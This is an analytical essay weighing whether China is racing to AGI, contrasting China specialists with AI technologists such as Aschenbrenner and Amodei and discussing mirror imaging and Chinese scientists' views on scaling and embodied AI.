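# China specialists and AI technologists on whether China is racing to AGI

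## The question and the two kinds of expert

Whether China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is disputed in American AI policy and in the study of Chinese politics. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many technologists, the people who build, fund or forecast AI systems, expect China's leaders to want AGI as much as American companies do, and to want to build it first. Many China specialists, whose expertise is Chinese politics, language or policy, think those leaders instead want AI to bring useful applications, economic growth and firm political control.

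Both descriptions circulate widely. Doug Burgum, the American interior secretary, has warned of an "AI arms race", and OpenAI has called China "determined to overtake us by 2030"; ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, collected both remarks in early 2025. Chow (2026) wrote in the *South China Morning Post* article *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and his co-authors called the race to AGI a "powerful, yet misleading narrative" in The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025). In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) described Chinese officials as intent on domestic uses of AI that they can monitor and steer, and Americans as believing that the first nation to reach superintelligence "wins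 everything".

A good deal of policy depends on who is right. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears in conversations about AI safety. It holds that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't slow down unless China does. China won't, so America can't. The premise that China won't slow down is a claim about a foreign government's intentions. Thompson had lost count of the people around the AI industry who said "Now, I'm not a China expert, but…" and then defended American strategy on such grounds.

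### What would count as racing

Definitions of AGI vary. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, defines it as AI that can reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has put the threshold at more than 80 per cent of human capabilities. The most common definition, according to The Wire China, is AI that matches or outperforms people on most cognitive tasks and so gives crucial strategic advantages to whoever develops it first. Anyone who accepts strategic advantage as part of the definition has already accepted that a sensible government would race.

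Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field, but politicians use the word loosely. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to call AI in general "super intelligence" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and the talks they set up are called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A Chinese official's use of the phrase in that setting isn't evidence of what he expects the technology to do.

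Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Diffusion means the spread of a technology through the economy, as opposed to advances at its frontier. A government can spend heavily on compute to support either diffusion or frontier advances.

It also helps to distinguish a state's intentions from its capabilities. VandeHei puts Chinese models about half a year behind the best American ones, but admits that nobody has a rock-solid way to measure the gap. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at two to three months. Both estimates concern capability. A company may be only slightly behind because it copies well and sells cheaply, even if it has no interest in AGI, and a shortage of chips might leave a government far behind however much it wanted AGI.

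Racing to AGI, as an intention, has three parts:

- The racer believes that AGI is feasible within years.
- The racer wants to have it before rivals do.
- The racer concentrates resources on getting it.

A government can want to lead in AI without expecting AGI. In April 2025 Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, as translated by Johnson (2025) in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. This is decent evidence that Xi wants China to be ahead in AI, but it doesn't show whether he expects AGI in five years, in fifty or at all. Spending is ambiguous too. Ordinary economic or military motives would have been enough to justify the $47 billion third round of China's state semiconductor fund.

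The test is demanding because anyone who says that China is racing has to establish all three parts. A government that wanted AGI first and spent heavily on it, but expected it around 2045, would not be racing in this sense, though American planners would still have reason to worry.

In early 2025, ChinaTalk published a debate on the question between two invented voices, a Believer and a Skeptic. They argue over whether Chinese policymakers are committed to AGI, whether the top labs think it feasible and imminent, whether investors are funding it, and whether DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had just startled the American industry, had changed the answer. A note at the end defines the slang term "AGI-pilled", which applies to OpenAI and Anthropic. It means believing that AI able to surpass people in essentially all relevant cognitive domains is possible and likely to arrive within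 years rather than decades, a belief that justifies large-scale investment.

The essay's anonymous author judged that the Skeptic won the debate, especially on government policy. There was no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, there was no central AGI project, and the leading Chinese labs had far less money than their American counterparts. Much of this argument rests on an absence of evidence. The author acknowledged this, calling the debate a snapshot and saying the picture would change if the government or major investors radically centralised resources while their public tone changed.

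The tone has since shifted somewhat. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned in November 2026 that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The piece did not call for slowing down, however, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. In *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan (2026) looked in February for signs that Beijing was taking over company data centres to pool their compute, and found none.

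### Which China

The ChinaTalk debate also criticises the question, saying it "assumes a monolith where none exists". The leadership of the Communist Party is at the top of the system, meaning Xi as general secretary and the Politburo, a body of roughly two dozen senior officials that sets priorities. The State Council, under Premier Li Qiang, is the government's cabinet. It issues national programmes such as the AI+ initiative of August 2025, which aims to put AI into industry, science, services and government. The five-year plan ranks above any single programme. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) calls it "a central orienting document for Chinese policy", and the current one runs to 2030.

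Ministries turn these priorities into funding rounds and rules. Provinces and cities add their own subsidies, laboratories and contests. According to Johnson, Inner Mongolia hosted a general-AI competition with more than 120 enterprises in 2023, and Beijing's municipal government backed an institute for general AI in 2020. Companies raise much of their own money and announce their own goals.

So a claim about "China" can be true at one level and false at another. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said "Our destination is AGI", and there is little reason to doubt him. But his remark isn't evidence of the government's aims. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology listed "AGI" as a funding focus alongside the Metaverse and brain-computer interfaces. Local officials' enthusiasm is also a poor guide to what the central government wants. In July 2025 Xi complained that officials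 always propose the same few kinds of project, including AI and computing power, and asked whether every province should really be developing in these directions (quoted in Jamestown's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism*). Companies disagree with each other too, and Robin Li, who runs Baidu, has called today's most powerful AI "far from AGI".

Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, would object to dividing China into separate actors in this way. He argues that the Party mobilises state bodies, elite laboratories and firms together, so a firm's ambitions are part of a state plan. He is right that the Party can direct companies when it chooses. But he bases his conclusion that the Party-state now sees general intelligence as "both attainable and necessary" partly on a speech in which Alibaba's Eddie Wu called AGI a certainty. The speech is good evidence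 of what Wu believes, or of what he wants investors to believe. Showing that the Politburo agrees takes a further argument, because the Party can command Wu without sharing his views.

### What each kind of expert sees

Technologists know how much it costs to train a model, how performance rises with compute, and which tasks inside an AI company a model can already do. Chan, a China technology analyst at the Brookings Institution, describes the strong American belief in "scaling laws", the idea that adding compute to current designs will lead all the way to AGI. Many also believe in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is aiming for fully automated AI that builds its own successor in 2028. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy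 Lab explains how this shapes talk of a race in San Francisco and Washington. If automating AI research is the decisive step, whoever does it first wins. This reasoning makes it easy to conclude that China must be racing too, without considering any evidence about China.

China specialists draw on their knowledge of how the political system usually behaves. In early 2025 DeepSeek's founder, Liang, met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi. ChinaTalk's Believer sees this as serious state recognition of a man who wants to build AGI. The Skeptic notes that the best seats went to the hardware makers Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD. The Skeptic also recalls that an earlier premier, Li Keqiang, courted Jack Ma of Alibaba in 2013, years before regulators turned against the company. Given that history, the meeting looks like a message to private business that the crackdown on technology firms was over. The Believer's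 reading is reasonable for someone who knows about DeepSeek but doesn't know this history.

The same background draws attention to what the Party fears. *Shooting the Suns*, in The Ideas Letter, explains the Party's outlook through *shehui guanli*, or "managing society", the idea that society is inherently unstable and the Party must watch and regulate it to prevent *luan*, or chaos. Chinese leaders learned from the Soviet collapse and the crisis of 1989 to detect grievances early. This outlook helps explain conduct that would look odd in a state bent on speed. Baidu had a first version of its chatbot ERNIE to show in March 2023, but waited months for regulators to finish their rules and grant a licence before opening it to the public.

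Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who studies Chinese AI policy, summarized the specialists' general position for Thompson. He said Xi sees AI as an "across-the-board enabler of a huge number of industries", hence the name AI+, as in AI plus manufacturing or AI plus scientific research. In the United States, he said, AGI "has always been the anchor", and Americans ask whether it is close whenever there is a safety incident or a model solves a big mathematical problem. Sheehan thinks China's leaders look at the same events "without the conclusion in mind".

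Sheehan is contrasting the frameworks each side uses to interpret new evidence. He isn't claiming that Beijing takes AI lightly or that the Americans are wrong about the technology. He says of Beijing's leaders that AI is now "far and away the technology they care the most about". Their framework can also change, and since they have no fixed conclusion about AGI, they could still reach one.

Sheehan grants that fear of the other side's progress pushes both countries forward, but he questions whether superintelligence would bring a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. A reader could accept either this doubt or his view of Beijing's outlook without accepting the other.

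Chan argues from history that Beijing treats AI as it treated electricity, computers and the internet, as a general-purpose technology that strengthens everything else, and that nobody "won" the internet. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he describes Chinese developers competing hard over efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical products. On this view, there is plenty of racing in China, but most of it is towards goals other than AGI.

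### Specialists who see AGI ambition, and technologists who doubt AGI

The division between the two camps is only a tendency, and some of the firmest claims that China wants AGI come from people who read Chinese professionally. Two of them are William Hannas, lead analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Huey-Meei Chang, a specialist on Chinese science and technology there. Chang does not fit neatly in either camp, since she trained in mathematical statistics and later taught Chinese-language document analysis to US government agencies, according to her biography at Improve the News. Kuo interviewed them in *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, where they said that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and that "Both sides are talking the same endgame." Part of their case depends on how to translate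 the Chinese term for AGI, which other specialists often translate as "general-purpose AI".

Their evidence goes beyond official language. According to CSET's summary of *China's Cognitive AI Research*, they assessed peer-reviewed Chinese papers and found many credible scholars pursuing AGI under a mandate to achieve a "first mover advantage". *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) then argued that China is pursuing both AGI and the integration of AI into its economy through embodied AI, meaning AI in robots, vehicles and other machines that learn from the physical world.

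Other specialists weigh the motives behind the same robots differently. MERICS (2026), a German research institute on China, lists the perceived benefits as growth, economic and military power and "(possibly)" AGI. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025), in *Embodied AI*, stress China's sluggish economy and ageing population, and say a lead in the AGI race might follow "in theory".

Hannas and Chang make a strong case that China is pursuing AGI. It is less clear whether China is racing, because their work covers its ambition more than its timing. Qian finds that Chinese researchers tend to imagine AGI emerging slowly, through robotics and feedback from the physical world. A state can sponsor such research for decades without expecting a result before 2030.

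Several analysts fall in between. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calls himself an "outlier" for thinking that Chinese firms are more AGI-pilled than most people believe. Sheehan could accept that claim without changing his view of Xi, since it is about firms. CNAS says AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one.

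Technologists are divided too. Chan names Yann LeCun and Andrej Karpathy, two prominent AI researchers, as sceptics of the short timelines that American executives give. Allen Zhu, a Chinese venture capitalist, once dismissed believers in AGI as "delusional", but by February 2025 he said that DeepSeek had almost converted him. Thompson lists Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who has worked in the White House, among the AI experts who have long insisted that China was not AGI-pilled. How soon AGI will come is a separate question from what the Politburo expects, so a technologist who is right that AGI is two years away could still be wrong to suppose that Xi thinks so.

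## The technologists' argument that China must be racing

Many technologists who expect China to race to AGI reason from the technology to the rival. If AGI is near, and as powerful as they think, no capable government could afford to let another have it first. In steps, the argument is:

1. AGI is feasible within a few years.
2. Whoever has it first gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A competent rival government will see this.
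4. China has the means to try.
5. So China is racing to AGI, or soon will be.

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known version of this argument in June 2024, in his book-length *Situational Awareness*. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI as soon as 2027, and Lawfare summarizes his definition of AGI as AI that can do complex knowledge work at or above human level. His chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, contains every step of the argument. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made a more guarded case in a series of essays since January 2025. Aschenbrenner now runs an AI hedge fund, according to Fortune (2025). Both men stand to make money if AI advances as fast as they predict, but they also know a great deal about how it advances.

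### AGI within a few years

Amodei's confidence rests on scaling laws. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) gives the example of a model that costs $1 million to train and solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks. A $10 million model might solve 40 per cent, and a $100 million model 60 per cent. Engineers also keep finding ways to get the same result for less money, and Amodei guesses that this cuts costs by a factor of about four each year. Companies put the savings into smarter models instead of spending less. From these trends he concludes that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

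Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied at the time that people had been telling him since 2017 that AGI was two years away. In May 2026 Anthropic published *2028*, a paper that forecasts the arrival of transformative AI by 2028. Ding reasonably asked in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* why the date had moved. But in June Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* put powerful AI a year or two away, in 2027 or 2028. His forecast had therefore slipped by about a year in seventeen months, whereas it would have slipped by the full seventeen months if AGI were always two years away.

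The abilities of current models also count against the sceptics. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's model, Claude, accounted for more than 80 per cent of the code going into the company's codebase, and that Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. Volume of code is an imperfect measure, and the median employee in a March survey put the gain in output closer to fourfold. In April Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview, a model that finds software vulnerabilities and chains them together without human help. Anthropic says the model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. By September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was calling for the industry to improve its models more slowly, partly because progress had been so fast since the summer.

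In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote that continued exponential progress "is not certain", though it has a decade-long record. But anyone who still thinks in December 2026 that AGI is decades away has to argue that progress will soon stall, whereas in 2024 they could point to how little the models could do unaided. AGI within a few years is still a forecast, but a careful government would now plan for it.

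### Would the first to get there dominate?

Aschenbrenner thinks the decisive military advantage would come from superintelligence, which he expects soon after AGI because AGI would automate AI research. His main illustration is the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition, with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner supposes that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's 20 or 30.

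Amodei imagines a data centre that holds the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to military strategy, 10 million to weapons research and so on. He similarly suggests that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

A country with nuclear weapons is hard to dominate because it can destroy its rival's cities, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably overcome even this deterrent. Better sensors could locate the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

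Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, has said something close to this in public. Sheehan told Thompson that nuclear security specialists "have a very hard time getting behind that idea". One reason, according to the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, is that many of China's nuclear systems are not on networks, so hackers, however clever, can't easily reach them. They add that a state that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might use it before that happened.

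Technologists can reply that nuclear specialists are judging by existing weapons, while a superintelligence would invent new ones. That may be true, and nobody can test it yet. But expertise in training models doesn't qualify technologists to judge, for example, whether a submarine could hide in the Pacific from sensors that don't exist yet.

Other objections concern how quickly militaries can adopt AI. Ding's historical research found that electricity changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Anthropic says AI will be different because a military could deploy a new capability in weeks. The ChinAI newsletter responds with an experiment at OpenAI, where three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. They had to reorganise their work around the AI agents and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up poor code,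 and an army has far more to reorganise. A reader of the newsletter objected that Ding hardly considers recursive self-improvement. The reader has a point, because electricity couldn't redesign itself or help an army adopt it.

It is also unclear whether a lead would last. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which worked in much the same way. Arbel and Tokson think the release of o1 itself helped competitors by showing them that the approach worked. They accept that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but say those leads depend on factories and hard-won manufacturing skill.

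Anthropic would answer that AI depends on hardware too. A company with more compute can run more experiments, discover better methods and use its models to build their successors, so an early advantage compounds. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would compound enough to make a lead of months permanent. In Amodei's own example, each further 20 percentage points of coding ability costs ten times as much as the last, and automated research would have to outpace these diminishing returns. Much of the disagreement about decisive advantage is over whether it would, and neither side has good evidence.

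In 2025 Amodei wrote only that there was "at least the possibility" of turning a temporary lead into a durable one. Anthropic was more cautious in its 2026 paper, warning against the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Anthropic still wanted democracies to be 12 to 24 months ahead.

Even a large lead is decisive only if its holder will use it. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks what America would do with a year's monopoly on AGI. It could sabotage Chinese laboratories, bomb them, buy China off, or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. America had the atomic bomb first and did not stop the Soviet Union from building one. Aschenbrenner's answer is that once America was clearly going to win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on superintelligence. In *The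 Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks the prior question of how a marginal lead in models becomes military domination when energy, factories, minerals and alliances also matter. He calls the argument "more asserted than demonstrated".

Doubts about decisive advantage also weaken the next step in the argument. If American nuclear specialists are right, their Chinese counterparts can presumably tell Xi the same thing, and a competent government that listened to them would have less reason to race. China's leaders could still race if they mistakenly believed in such an advantage, but the argument would then depend on their beliefs rather than their competence.

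### What China could do

Aschenbrenner and Amodei disagree about the means China has to compete. In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected China to outbuild the United States and steal its algorithms. He thought Huawei's AI chips were two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money, but that a determined state could bear that handicap. He expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He also thought security at American laboratories was so weak that China could steal the algorithms or even a finished model.

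In 2025 Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost everyone would need millions of chips, and that China would get that many only if export controls failed. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese companies make up some of the shortfall with smuggled chips and rented data centres abroad. They also use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In his September essay, Amodei again asked Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

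Amodei's argument for his policy doesn't depend on China racing. If Chinese companies obtained millions of chips for commercial reasons and built powerful AI with them, the Party would still control it. He fears what an authoritarian state could do with such AI, whatever the state originally planned.

Technologists are most useful on how quickly a follower can catch up. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, America would have about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector. If the compute needed to train a given model falls fourfold each year, a follower with a fixed one-eleventh of the leader's compute must wait log 11 / log 4, or about 1.7 years, before it can train what the leader trains today. With half the leader's compute, it would wait six months. The calculation is crude, since it assumes that the follower learns of every improvement at once and uses its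 compute as the leader does. Copying shortens the wait, and Anthropic says that three Chinese companies ran more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

So China can follow America closely with much less compute, but it's less clear that it can reach AGI first. Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as "fast followers", who can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and build on the results. That strategy seems sensible unless one already believes that a lag of several months could be decisive.

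### What Beijing would have to believe

The evidence so far has been about machines, weapons and money. But the claim that a competent rival will recognize the value of AGI is about what people in Beijing think, and technical knowledge can't settle it.

Aschenbrenner supports this claim by arguing that the same leaps in capability will wake up both the American government and the Chinese Communist Party. He writes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", and then describes its record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and mass surveillance. This record is a good reason to fear what the Party would do with superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the Party expects to have it. He concludes that America should "operate under the assumption" of an all-out Chinese effort. That is a defensible way to plan against a dangerous rival, but it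 isn't an estimate of how likely the effort is.

Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that if the two countries were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing the technology forward. Quartz summarised his January 2026 essay as arguing that AI's strategic value is too obvious for anyone in the race to be trusted to slow down. Both arguments depend on the two governments valuing AI as Amodei does, and he has spent twelve years working on it. Assuming that they do risks mirror imaging, the intelligence analysts' term for attributing one's own beliefs to a foreign leader.

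In its May paper, Anthropic says the Party is "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power. It cites tens of billions of dollars in state support for AI and semiconductors, and the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Like Xi's remarks to the Politburo, this is better evidence that the Party wants to lead in AI than that it believes in AGI. The two chip programmes the paper names, Made in China 2025 and the national semiconductor fund, date from the mid-2010s, years before ChatGPT.

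The American government's behaviour does not fit the argument well. Most of the leading laboratories were in the United States, and the government could have asked their staff for a briefing at any time. Yet in 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that it was only slowly starting to move. He also describes Google as needing a year and a half to wake up after ChatGPT appeared, though Google's own researchers had invented the transformer, the design ChatGPT uses. Competent, well-informed organisations can be slow to reach Aschenbrenner's conclusion, so Beijing may be slow too, or it may look at the same evidence and disagree.

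Chinese reactions to Amodei's September essay are weak evidence of whether China is racing to AGI. The state-backed *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to hold back Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). But a government would resent losing access to chips whether it wanted them for a race to AGI or for factories and hospitals.

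### Racing now, or racing once it wakes up

In 2024, Aschenbrenner described an all-out Chinese effort as something to expect "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", not as something already under way. Dean Ball took a similar view on the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025. He was thankful that China didn't seem "that AGI-pilled", but he worried that it would become so late, because a government that starts believing in AGI when it is already far behind has to pay more to catch up and may do something dangerous.

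This conditional claim is much harder to refute than the claim that China is racing now, because it is compatible with nearly everything China specialists say about current policy. Beijing could care mainly about robots and factories today and still change course after a shock. But without a date or a trigger, the claim is compatible with any evidence, because its proponents can always say that China hasn't started racing yet.

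Aschenbrenner expected the Party to take notice as capabilities leapt each year, AI began to automate software engineering, revenue soared and companies built trillion-dollar computing clusters. The first two have happened, so his prediction can now be partly tested, and the results are mixed. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst, whom Anthropic quotes, reacted to Mythos by writing that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. China's five-year plan of March 2026 speaks of exploring paths towards AGI, and Zilan Qian in ChinaTalk calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". Beijing is therefore showing some interest in AGI, but much less than a race would involve. If American laboratories fully automate their research and Beijing carries on as before, Aschenbrenner's prediction will look poor.

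Evidence that China's leaders had understood the American argument and rejected it would count against the technologists more than inaction would. The leaders might conclude that self-improving AI will run into diminishing returns, or that following is cheaper than leading. They might also accept that AGI is near but hold it back because it threatens the Party's control. Aschenbrenner considers the possibility that the Party will stifle AI with regulation, and says he "wouldn't count on it". He also dismisses hopes for a treaty, because he thinks any government that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see that dominance was at stake. If Beijing accepted inspections and kept to limits on its most advanced models, at a real sacrifice to itself, that would be strong evidence against him.

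The conditional claim could hold even if Chinese officials say nothing about AGI. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, says its system discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. ChinaTalk notes that neither described this as recursive self-improvement. China could therefore acquire much of what a race requires without anyone announcing one. But every software company wants to automate its coding, whatever it believes about AGI.

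The conditional claim can also serve as an argument against an American race. Branwen thinks America could well reach AGI first, since winning is easy when no one else is racing. But he expects that victory to lead Xi to declare a national emergency and China to race to build its own AGI within about a year. Ball says Americans should stop talking about winning permanent hegemony through AI, and wants the two governments to start sharing information about what their systems can do. Aschenbrenner instead wants America to lock down its laboratories and build a lead of about two years before Beijing recognizes the importance of AGI.

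## Attributing Silicon Valley's beliefs to Chinese leaders

American intelligence analysts have long engaged in mirror imaging. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) describes this as filling gaps in knowledge by assuming that the other side will do what the United States would do in the same circumstances. A sentence that begins "if I were running the Indian Government" is a warning sign. In 1998 American agencies assumed that fear of American sanctions would hold back India's new government, and they failed to foresee its nuclear test. The admiral who reviewed the failure called this the "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set".

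The book grew out of articles that Heuer wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. He accepts that analysts will sometimes have to use mirror imaging because they have no insight into a foreign leader's thinking, but he warns them never to put much confidence in the result.

The error starts with a lack of evidence, because Chinese officials say little in public about when AGI will arrive or what will follow, while Americans argue about both almost daily. According to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, outsiders fill the gap with their own assumptions, and some wonder whether China is hiding a Manhattan Project.

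A technologist may then ask what a sensible leader would do in Xi's place. The technologist believes that AGI is near and decisive, and so gives the imagined leader the same belief. The political scientist Robert Jervis complained in *Deterrence and Perception* that statesmen too often assume their counterparts see the world as they do, make little effort to check, and trust the assumption more than the evidence warrants.

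New evidence may not correct a mistaken view of what Chinese leaders believe. Jervis (1968) argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that people fit new information to the theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident of the theory. Before Germany invaded Norway in 1940, the British and Norwegians detected German ships heading that way. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and took their course as confirmation, though an invasion fleet would have set out on the same course. China's spending on chips is similarly ambiguous, since China could be spending the money whether or not it is racing to AGI.

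Mirror imaging is faulty reasoning, but its conclusion can still be true. Jervis points out that Churchill was right about Hitler even though he, much like Chamberlain, interpreted each Nazi action to fit his prior beliefs.

Mirror imaging can also lead analysts to underestimate a rival's ambitions. In 1977 American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence because South Africa had no enemy on whom it could use a bomb. An American who thinks AGI is hype, and concludes that Xi must think so too, is making the same mistake.

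### The beliefs that Americans carry over

The argument that China must be racing assigns at least four American beliefs to Beijing:

- AGI will arrive within a few years.
- Bigger language models, trained with more compute, are the way to reach it.
- Progress will suddenly accelerate once AI can do AI research.
- There is a finish line, and whoever crosses it first wins lastingly.

Chinese labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an Asia Society report by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) on July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. That is close to Aschenbrenner's definition. But the labs don't think of AGI as conscious or godlike, and they treat it as one long-term goal among several.

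Outside the labs, the term "AGI" can mean very little. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian examined an online community called "Way to AGI", which claimed 8 million members in 2025. Its wiki recommends 129 foreign sources of information, only three of which focus explicitly on AGI. Much of the rest of the site teaches people to build simple chatbots and make money from them. An American who assumed that the members meant what OpenAI means by AGI would overestimate how many of them believe in it. Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, said in the interview transcribed by Geopolitechs that most people in companies who talk about AGI use the term to raise money and attract attention.

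Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and saw current AI as a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also thought it unclear whether China's top leaders regard AGI as desirable at all. This is direct evidence about Chinese beliefs, which mirror imaging lacks, but the article names none of the advisers, and a leader can overrule his advisers. The article is also more than a year old, and the models have improved a great deal since. The Asia Society's more recent report still describes AGI as a long-term goal, but it covers the labs' view rather than the Politburo's.

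There is more evidence on Chinese scientists' views of scaling. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects statements by leading scientists at China's main AI institutes, which show widespread doubt that language models alone would lead to general AI. Zhu was the bluntest, comparing China's achievements with language models to climbing Everest when the real goal is to reach the moon. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), has built several large models and thinks that scaling "still has a long way to go", but he also thinks that human-level AI will need a body. Huang Tiejun, a former director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wants to combine language models with brain-inspired AI and with machines that learn by acting on their surroundings.

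Some of these scientists have a stake in the alternatives. Zhu founded his institute on the premise that language models are a dead end, and Zeng Yi, another critic, runs a laboratory for brain-inspired AI. Hannas and colleagues also searched for Chinese papers on language models and general AI, kept 63 of the 78 they found, and highlighted 24 that tackle weaknesses in the models. But several of the 24 are ordinary engineering papers, on topics such as cheaper ways to fine-tune a model, and their authors may not doubt scaling. Some of the criticisms have also become less convincing. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, listed weak logical reasoning among the models' major flaws, which is hard to reconcile with a model that now chains software vulnerabilities together unaided.

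Still, the doubts are real, so it is unsafe to assume that Chinese leaders hear the same advice about scaling as American officials do. But the doubts don't show that China has no interest in AGI, because a government could reject Silicon Valley's approach and still race to AGI by another. Hannas and colleagues call general AI a state-sponsored goal and treat China's variety of methods as a strength, since American companies have bet so heavily on one.

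The evidence is mixed on whether Chinese leaders think the AI race has a finish line. Huang Ping, who studies innovation at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, wrote in September 2025 that America wants absolute victory in AI while China should aim for rough parity. His essay, which appears in English in Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*, predicts a long tug-of-war. But he also expects early movers to win a large prize, because whoever first masters computing power, algorithms and data may set the rules of the future digital economy. Jervis observed that a statesman may know a rival is on the opposing team and still not see that the rival is playing "an entirely different game", but the game Huang describes seems only partly different. Huang is also an academic giving advice, so his views are weak evidence of Xi's.

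### Self-improvement through robots

As for sudden acceleration, many Chinese scientists do expect AI to improve itself. In a 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian argues that they picture the process differently from American labs, which imagine a loop made of software. The loop Qian finds in Chinese writing passes through the physical world.

Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, describes first building a brain that can handle language and images and judge the physical world, then giving it hands and feet. In his description, the system acts, uses the results as a training signal to modify its own model, and acts again.

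Qian traces each part of this loop through the work of other Chinese companies and scientists. The brain has to be multimodal, taking in images and sound as well as text. It also needs a world model to predict how its surroundings will change when it acts. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence says the industry is moving from predicting the next word to predicting the next state of the world, and it predicted that world models would become the main path to AGI in 2026.

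Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, considers embodied AI crucial for machines to understand the physical world. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who pioneered the field in China in the 1980s, sees three stages on the way to AGI: language models that interact with people, then software agents that interact with virtual worlds, and finally machines with bodies that interact with the physical world.

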